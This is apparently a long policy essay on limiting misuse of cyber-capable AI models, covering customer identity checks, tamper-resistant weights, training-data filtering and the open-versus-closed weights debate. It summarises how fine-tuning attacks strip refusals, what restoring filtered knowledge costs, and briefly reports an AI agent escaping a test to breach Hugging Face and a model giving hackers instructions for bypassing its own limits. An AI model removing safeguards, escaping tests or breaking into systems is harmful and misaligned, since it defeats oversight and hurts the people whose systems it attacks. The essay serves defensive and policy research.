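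### Stolen accounts, privacy and exclusion

The most practical objection to vetting is that criminals will use other people's accounts. Verified accounts are worth more than ordinary ones, which makes them better targets for thieves. Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key that can't be copied to another device. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on 15 December and already prohibits them in the higher tiers.

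A physical key doesn't stop a customer from willingly lending or selling access. For that, the companies rely on contracts and on knowing whom to blame. OpenAI's terms make participating companies responsible for everything done with their approved accounts, and for any costs to OpenAI from third parties' claims if someone uses those accounts in breach of the terms. One reason to ask for a trading history is that a shell company with no assets has much less to lose under such terms than a registered security firm.

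The privacy objection is more serious for security work than for most other uses. A tester's conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, so a store of them would be very valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control. As Egan and Heim argue, checks by sellers of computing power intrude less, because billing records already contain the necessary information. But these checks also reveal much less, so a policy that relies on them to protect privacy will catch fewer people.

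Vetting inevitably excludes some honest people too. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. According to an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about an organisation, but they can count against researchers because of where they live. Independent researchers anywhere can apply only for the lowest tier at either company, though some find more flaws than many firms do.

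Mistakes add to this. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher said OpenAI had rejected them even though the identity check succeeded and Anthropic had approved them immediately. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. One complaint doesn't establish how often this happens, but OpenAI has since acknowledged a fault in its verification of individual Daybreak Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Neither arrangement is an independent appeal, which would matter more if governments made vetting compulsory.

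The cost of an identity check matters less to security professionals than it would to ordinary customers of a training service. A $5 check would add almost a fifth to the clinic's $27 training bill, though the clinic would pay for it only once. Human review limits the system more than cost does. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but says decisions are currently taking longer because of high demand. No company could give that much attention to every customer who fine-tunes a model, so a training service would have to reserve it for the few whose training jobs or chosen models seemed risky.

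None of these improvements helps when someone trains a deepfake model at home or downloads a language model that somebody else has already altered, because nobody has an opportunity to ask for identification. The gap is narrower for the largest models. They need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to run or retrain one must rent machines, and the seller of computing power could check who they are. Egan and Heim's proposal mostly doesn't cover these rentals, because it concerns training above a high threshold and leaves out the computing needed to run a finished model.

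### Whom identity checks could deter

Identity checks deter people who expect to be held responsible and have no easy alternative. For example, they can deter an employee of a security firm who is tempted to use the firm's access for a private break-in, because the provider knows the employer and keeps the records. Checks should also deter some opportunists who would try a harmful request anonymously but not after proving who they are. They keep out ineligible people too, such as children, whom OpenAI excludes from Daybreak.

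Professional fraudsters are harder to deter because they already obtain false identities as part of their business. For them, an identity check is mainly an expense, which can still matter if each fraud earns little or if the provider cancels accounts faster than the fraudsters can replace them.

A well-funded state group can afford almost any expense involved in passing verification. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign got help from Claude Code by lying about the purpose of their work. A similar group that wanted Red Team Access today would need a plausible company with a history and certified staff. It could probably create one, but this would take months and leave a trail for investigators. It could also avoid verification by downloading GLM-5.3, so verification is most useful while the models that require it remain clearly better than the open ones.

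Fear of being identified also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or doesn't plan to hide. The man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas in 2025, for example, intended to die. In such cases, knowing the customer's name helps only if the provider notices the planning and reports it, and someone acts on the report in time.

People who make sexual deepfakes may in principle be the easiest group to deter, because many have jobs, families and reputations, and would have a lot to lose if their names were attached to the images. But they are also the group most able to do all of the training at home.

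## Making released weights resist retraining

When someone downloads a model and retrains it on their own hardware, no provider can inspect the job or ask who they are, so any protection has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried training a model's safeguards to survive later changes to the weights, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that an attacker has nothing to uncover.

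Nobody has shown that either approach prevents misuse permanently, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since an attacker with enough money can train a model from scratch. A more useful way to judge a protection is by how much it adds to the attacker's bill:

added cost = cost of a usable harmful model made from the protected weights − cost of one made from the same weights without the protection

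Resistance to retraining can be measured by the data, skilled work and computing an attacker needs to remove a safeguard and still have a usable model. Usability is part of the measure because some attacks that defeat a safeguard also ruin the model. Ordinary refusal training adds very little resistance, since a little cheap fine-tuning removes it.

### Practising against the attacker

An early attempt to do better was TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built by having the model's developer rehearse the attack:

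1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard to the model.
2. The developer makes a copy and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. A test measures how well the safeguard held up in the altered copy.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would have held up better, while a second term in the calculation penalises any loss of ordinary ability.

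The rehearsal then repeats with other attacks, 750 times in all for dangerous knowledge. The defense's success depended heavily on what the third step measured. Trying to make the attacker's training error as large as possible sent the error up sharply for a few training steps, but it then fell and the attack recovered. Making the model as uncertain as possible about its next word worked throughout the attack.

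"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless expert knowledge that stands in for knowledge of weapons. Guessing would score 25%. On biology, the model scored 70.5% without protection and 28.1% with TAR. After as many as 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the model protected by the best earlier method rose back to 61.3%. TAR also kept chemistry and cybersecurity scores below 29% on average after the attacks.

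This protection reduced the model's accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, from about 68% to 57%. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting harmful knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model still answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. The defence was less reliable against lighter methods such as low-rank adaptation, a serious weakness because those methods are the cheapest.

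### Giving a reward nothing to choose between

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that the attacker would train on examples. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence aimed at attackers who train with a reward. GRPO learns nothing from answers that all score the same, so when a model gives almost exactly the same refusal every time, training with a harmful reward has no better answer to reinforce.

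The researchers measure the variety of a model's answers by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, *H* is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, *H* is about 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of a training update can't exceed a constant times the square root of the model's average entropy. Moving from the first case to the second would therefore lower that limit by a factor of about 3.5.

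Simply training the model to have low entropy on harmful requests didn't work well. Its answers to unfamiliar requests still varied, and the attacker's reward reinforced the harmful ones. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence too, with low entropy as the reward, so that the model is trained on a wider range of its own answers. It also adds a little random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. This hardly affects normal use, but an attacker who trains the model away from refusing amplifies the noise, and the answers turn into gibberish.

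After attacks with four kinds of reinforcement learning on three models with three to eight billion parameters, no more than 2% of the protected models' answers to two sets of harmful requests were harmful, compared with 43% to 86% for unprotected models. Scores on arithmetic, mathematics and general knowledge fell by only about 0.3%.

The protection was weaker when the attacker's training requests were unlike those the defender had prepared for. When requests were framed as role-play or invented scenarios, about 14% of answers were harmful, although adding some requests of this kind to the defender's training fixed the problem. More fundamentally, TokenBuncher makes only one kind of training harder, and an attacker can start with harmful examples and switch to a reward later. When the researchers tested this mixed attack, it still made the model more harmful, though the model lost some of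 its mathematical ability.

### TamperBench

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences against. They often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best survive several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). TamperBench was meant to settle such disagreements by running the same attacks on everything it tests.

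Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected, including one with TAR. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two imitated an honest user who fine-tunes on harmless data, and six trained the model on harmful material in various forms. The ninth altered the model's internal activations as it ran, without changing its weights.

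For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 different settings. They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. They scored ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful result that lowered that score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the results would have been misleading. The most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B, for example, had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

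Every model failed, with the worst attack on each producing a harm score above 0.74. For the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters, that worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, the method Murphy and colleagues had used on commercial models. Even the harmless fine-tuning raised harm scores somewhat.

TAR lowered the worst harm score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the original scored 45%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR reduced ordinary ability a good deal more on this test than on the one its developers had used.

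The researchers also applied seven published defences, including TAR, to three models. None of the resulting 21 models withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

Some defences helped against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that unknowingly trains on a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop someone who has the weights and can choose how much harmful data to use.

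It isn't clear how a developer's ordinary post-training affects resistance. Post-trained Qwen3 models usually ended up less harmful than their base versions. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. Post-trained Llama-3 models ended up more harmful than their base versions, mainly at one billion parameters, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. So a developer can't assume that either a base or a post-trained release is safer.

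All 21 models are small by current standards, although early tests suggest that larger models are no more resistant. The same harmful fine-tuning that gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a score of 0.83 gave the 70-billion-parameter version 0.93. The benchmark also leaves out TokenBuncher, and none of its nine attacks trained the model with a reward, so the good results for that defence still come only from its developers.

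Defences that protect refusals seem to make retraining only slightly harder. An attacker may need a few dozen short training runs to find settings that work, and a coding agent can do that. Longer training also helps the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker continues past the short training runs that researchers often test.

### Leaving the knowledge out

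Refusals are easy to remove partly because the model has already learned the information it is withholding. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

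The researchers first had a language model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training set. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored some of them. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

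The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that models could answer by guessing from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

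The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous topics.

The main limitation is that a user can supply the missing knowledge when the model runs. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. This matters for agents because many can search the web. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person could find the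 same facts by searching without the model, though a novice might still need the model to explain them.

Researchers tried to go further by training models on false information about biological threats. This often raised their scores on the biology test, possibly because the models learned to guess better from text that merely sounded like biology.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took close to ten hours on an H200 processor, or about $50. They treat this as roughly the cost of undoing the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted the same amount of training. Either way, an attacker who could afford that run could probably afford several more.

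Suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of documents, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. The researchers think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Someone with the expertise to assemble truly dangerous material would also need the model less.

Getting the data to retrain a model is no obstacle when that data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues left all viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models of up to three billion parameters, which learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, most of which are publicly available, restored the lost performance for at most $79.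 At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, this took less than half a per cent of the computing used for the original training. The cost rose steeply with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models. These tests measured how well the models predicted properties of proteins, which is very different from measuring an ability to cause harm.

Removing individual tokens from training data can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to other subjects than document filtering. In their largest models, it made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient.

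That figure measures how little a model learns from the filtered data, but an attacker would retrain it on different data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about one billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after ordinary filtering and 0.23 million after token-level filtering. Their own method filters the data and also, every 50 training steps, trains the model to predict some of the removed medical documents *worse*. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with ordinary filtering.

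The table converts these results to dollars. The last two prices are calculated from token counts, assuming an H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

| What the developers did | Parameters | Training the attacker needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out text on biological threats | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, perhaps more | About $50 |
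| Filtered out viral proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours on an H100 | $47 to $79 |
| Filtered out medical text | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Filtered out medical text and trained against it | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | About 3 cents |

Multiplying the attacker's computing cost by 20 raised it here from a fraction of a cent to three cents, so researchers should report the absolute cost of defeating a defence as well as the ratio. Three cents probably understates the cost for an attacker who wants correct answers, since predicting medical text is easier than answering medical questions. On medical exams, the model trained against the subject still scored lower than the one that was only filtered after about 16 million tokens of retraining. Glarou and Jaggi found that the ratio grew with model size, from 3 at about 0.1 billion parameters to 20 at one billion.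 Nobody knows whether this continues in models large enough to be dangerous.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering out toxic text has been less successful. Other researchers who tried it sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. Rudeness and a willingness to comply are general tendencies that a model can acquire without any particular document. The same probably applies to fraud and political persuasion, which mostly require fluent writing.

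Hacking is harder to classify. Some of it depends on specific facts that a filter could remove, such as the details of a known flaw. But much of it consists of reading code closely and working out what it will do in unusual circumstances, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. A filter strict enough to prevent unintended gains in hacking skill like GLM-5.3's would have to remove a lot of ordinary programming material, which would make the model worse at writing secure software.

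None of the filtering experiments described here tested this directly, but they do show that models also get worse at neighbouring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model against medicine, its error rose by 0.59 on biology questions, compared with 0.16 on general ones and 4.09 on medical ones. Programming is probably at least as close to hacking as biology is to medicine. TAR lowered the model's general accuracy less when protecting against cybersecurity knowledge than when protecting against biology, by 7.5 points compared with 12.6. That doesn't show that the model could still program, because the test consisted of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

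Missing hacking skills may also come back more easily. The protein models relied heavily on data about each family of viruses, yet further training on non-viral proteins alone restored part of their lost ability. Someone trying to restore a model's hacking ability could train it on the enormous amount of public code that no filter would remove, and on practice challenges that a program can score.

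Filtering pictures of private people out of the training data does not prevent sexual deepfakes, because the user supplies the photographs. A developer could also remove sexual images from the data, but a user could supply those too and retrain the model on them.

Even where filtering works well, an attacker won't bother to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge if an equally capable unfiltered model is available, so filtering hinders them no more than switching models would. If a developer somehow removed hacking skills from its next open model, it would make little difference to attackers who had already downloaded GLM-5.3. Filtering would help more in biology if the developers of all the strongest open models did it before any of them released a model that had the knowledge.

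## Openness weighed against containment

A developer that worries about what people will do with its model's weights can choose not to publish them, but whether developers should withhold weights is now publicly debated. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a dispute between Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours more caution. Neither man is neutral, because both companies have a lot of money at stake: Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

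### What people gain from public weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for danger, also explains why people want open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that an organisation can run an open model privately, without sending data back to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task for the cost of the computing. The developer can't later change or withdraw the model, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

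That last benefit mattered in practice in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer for 18 days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after that order, and no company can switch off the copies people have downloaded.

OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, has made the privacy argument too. Its *Open weights and AI for all* says open models suit governments and institutions whose data cannot leave the country. It calls open versus closed AI a "false choice" and says both are needed.

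Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. If a few companies hold all the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. A breach the month before supports this argument. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests for help.

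Enough harm could still outweigh all these benefits. Supporters of openness usually reply that critics should look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that from tools already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor should first name a specific threat, then establish how much of that harm people can already do and how well existing defences work. The assessor should then ask what risk an open model adds, how hard that added risk is to defend against, and which assumptions the answer depends on. When they compared earlier studies of misuse with this standard, they found the research too thin to establish the marginal risk. For instance, a study might show that a model would provide dangerous information without checking whether a search engine would provide it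 too.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It also advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the risks grew. People often cite only the advice against restrictions, but the NTIA was judging the models of 2024 and didn't rule out restrictions on later ones.

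### Why release is different from other mistakes

The case for containment starts from the fact that a developer can't undo a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper led by Seger, argued that for some very capable models the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should look for other ways to provide those benefits. This is consistent with what she says now, since someone can worry about both concentrated power and irreversible release.

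A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve a safeguard after someone defeats it, or withdraw the model. AISI says a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which a user can remove cheaply. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it postponed its own open model for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying that this model "can't be deprecated."

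Monitoring may also deter attackers whom refusals wouldn't stop. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that even hackers who could talk a closed model into helping had a reason to avoid it, because the provider's logs would expose their methods and targets if anyone discovered the attack. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because a group can run it privately on eight H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere". This is plausible, though Saxe has no figures on how many attackers the logs deterred, and they didn't deter the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign.

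OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes a narrower argument in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026). He explains that OpenAI began giving its hacking abilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers, and warns that the next open model would probably speed up the threat. He is fairly optimistic about the longer term, when AI should help people find old flaws and write safer code. As a small example, he describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website, where it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour.

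On this view, containment can be temporary. It has to last only long enough for defenders to make repairs like Brockman's, which took an hour, to systems more important than his website.

### How many months a restriction buys

Two government institutes have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at the time, and about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In hacking, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

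| Comparison | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months |

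The gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI puts it at four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer figure comes mainly from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, so none of these results shows how long it takes an open model to match a closed one against a company that defends itself.

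The estimated gap between open and closed models could be too short or too long. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had built and kept private, which suggests that public benchmarks may overstate the open model's ability and make the gap look shorter than it is. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker might, so its results may understate what they can do.

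Gaps between past models are also an unreliable guide to the next model. In July, American and British testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, couldn't get a program to run code of its choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the result as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, produced complete exploits in 12% of attempts on the same benchmark. AISI had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

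The models that catch up also tend to have weaker safeguards. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious requests, it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It did somewhat better in CAISI's tests than in SaferAI's, where it refused nothing, probably because the tests differed in how openly they stated a bad intention.

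### Estimating what a restriction avoids

A rough calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about:

harm avoided = monthly harm through the model × share of misusers with no substitute × months until an equal model appears

Suppose people would do 10 units of harm a month with a model if its developer published the weights. One in five of them has no other tool that would do the job, and somebody else will publish an equal model in four months. (The calculation treats all misusers as equally harmful.) Keeping the weights private then avoids

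10 × 0.20 × 4 = 8 units

The other four-fifths of the harm happens anyway, and after four months all of it does.

The lost benefits can be calculated the same way. If the model would do 6 units of good a month and half of its honest users have nothing comparable, withholding it for 4 months loses 6 × 0.50 × 4 = 12 units, more than the 8 it saves. If the developer instead gives vetted users access through its own service, so that only a tenth of the good is lost, the loss falls to 2.4 units and the restriction is worthwhile.

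The number of months appears in both calculations, so it affects how much is at stake but not which side is larger. In June, former White House adviser David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Unless defenders use the time to reduce later harm, whether the lead is four months or nine matters less than whether honest users or misusers can more easily get a substitute. A hospital may have rules against using a foreign model, whereas a criminal doesn't, but the hospital can more easily pass a vetting process.

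Disagreement about the first term, monthly harm, is mostly about how to interpret the lack of reported attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does, but only slightly. If the model led to one serious attack a month on average, the chance of seeing none in 39 days would still be about 28%. If investigators could trace only one in four of those attacks to the model, the chance would rise to about 73%. Several years without an attributed attack would be much stronger evidence.

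The marginal-risk argument is mainly about the second term, the share of misusers without a substitute. This share depends on who else is holding back, as these invented figures show:

| Who withholds the model | Monthly harm | Share with no substitute | Months | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, while a rival is about to publish a similar model | 10 | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every company in one country | 10 | 20% | 4 | 8 |
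| Every leading developer in the world | 10 | 80% | 12 | 96 |

A restriction that is nearly pointless when one company adopts it can be very effective when all of them do, which is why American developers' caution achieves so little on its own. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, written as Presidents Trump and Xi prepared to discuss the subject, Hall argues that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. An agreement between the two governments could raise the second and third terms at once. It would also increase the benefits lost, because honest users would have no alternative either.

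In August, Z.ai was better placed than almost any other developer of open models to prevent harm by holding back a model on its own. By its own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so attackers who wanted an open model for exploit work had no close substitute.

### Between publishing and withholding

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skill. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also promised to scan open-source projects for flaws and to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users.

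The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they came without the permissive MIT licence that GLM-5.2 had, and that running the model takes at least 217 GB, which it calls brutal. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, still soon showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release before. He took this as a sign that China was managing these risks in a more sophisticated way. Critics doubted that the safeguards would be very effective once people could alter the model. Z.ai partly agreed, acknowledging that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

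The critics seem to be right about the safeguards. Z.ai had described three protections: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. A company can run the first two on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to. Only the refusal training remains, and Fasano and colleagues got past it with techniques that all failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They tested the model as released, so their result doesn't show whether the extra two weeks made it harder to misuse.

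Two weeks is a very short restriction. With the same figures as before, it prevents 10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 1 unit of harm. A delay is worth much more if defenders use it to make repairs. If two weeks of repairs reduced later harm by one unit a month, they would prevent 12 units of harm over the following year.

There was little time for such repairs. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was still withholding details of the other 2,383. Maintainers may have quietly fixed some of these. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who can't fix much of such a backlog in a fortnight, and anyone who downloaded the model could start looking for the same flaws. By contrast, Anthropic's partners had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before a similar open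 model arrived.

Even so, the delay set a useful precedent. A company that has held back a model because of its capabilities will find it harder to call such delays impractical, and the next one could be longer. Wagner compared the plan to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with openness treated as an asset.

Developers have other options between full openness and full containment. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss but kept its stronger models closed. A developer could also give vetted users access to a closed model without promising to publish it later. Or it could share the weights with outside researchers under contract, which would preserve some of the research benefits of openness, though a copy might leak.

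A developer could also wait to publish a model until an equally capable open model exists. Publishing then adds very little harm, because almost everyone already has a substitute, and the developer's users get most of the benefits a few months late. If every developer followed this rule, though, nobody would publish first. Supporters of containment might welcome that, but it would leave users with only closed models at the frontier.

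### Small increases that add up

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer deciding alone, but developers can use it to justify a long series of releases that nobody would have approved all at once. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a month, and eight companies each publish a model that adds five more. Each company can truthfully say that its own model raised the total by 5% or less, even though the eight models together raised it by 40%. The last company's figure is under 4%, because the earlier releases had already raised the monthly total to 135.

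Comparing a new open model with existing ones can permit gradual increases in dangerous capability. In OpenAI's test, an altered version of gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, a difference small enough to accept. The next developer can then compare its model with gpt-oss. Something similar may be happening with exploits. Z.ai reports that ExploitBench scores for open models rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, all within about ten weeks.

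Measuring every release against a fixed date would show the total. But it would also attribute to the eighth company attacks that would have happened without its release, and that refusing the release wouldn't prevent. A company acting alone needs to know what its own release adds, while a government writing a rule for all eight companies needs to know what all the releases add together, since the rule could prevent the whole 40%. Much of the argument about marginal risk comes from people using the comparison suited to a single company to judge a rule for all of them, or the reverse.

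Hardly anyone measures uplift before a model is released. Without that evidence, requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would block its release, while requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous would allow it. The NTIA put the burden of proof on critics in 2024, when models were weaker and a mistake would have done less harm.

### Tools that defenders can't get

Containment may restrict people who follow rules more than those who don't. When Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in, American models refused its requests for help, while attackers had access to GLM-5.2. According to Axios, some hackers had got instructions from the model for bypassing its own limits.

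Supporters of containment reply that vetted access solves this problem, and it probably solves much of it for companies that apply before an incident, as Brockman advises. But approval takes time, and a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night needs help that evening. It can use an open model already on its own machines without anyone's permission. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work, so defenders may not have to accept a much worse tool.

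Defenders also use strong models to find out what attackers will soon be able to do. One security researcher, who asked Axios not to name him, worried that restrictions on American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate those abilities.

Saxe regards open models as the greater danger because nobody can monitor them, and he therefore wants closed models to be less restricted. Their providers watch for misuse around the clock, so wider access would help defenders at fairly little risk, even if some attackers get in too. By his account, defenders have so far fixed the flaws that AI finds much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. If that continues, wide access to monitored models would help more than it hurts. It might not continue, because AI has made finding flaws quick, but installing a fix on a hospital's old equipment is still slow.

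A model's price affects this balance too. AISI estimates that running one of its longest simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Cheap models help a small charity check its own systems, but it has to find the flaw before an attacker does. They also let a criminal try hundreds of targets, and only one of those attempts has to succeed.

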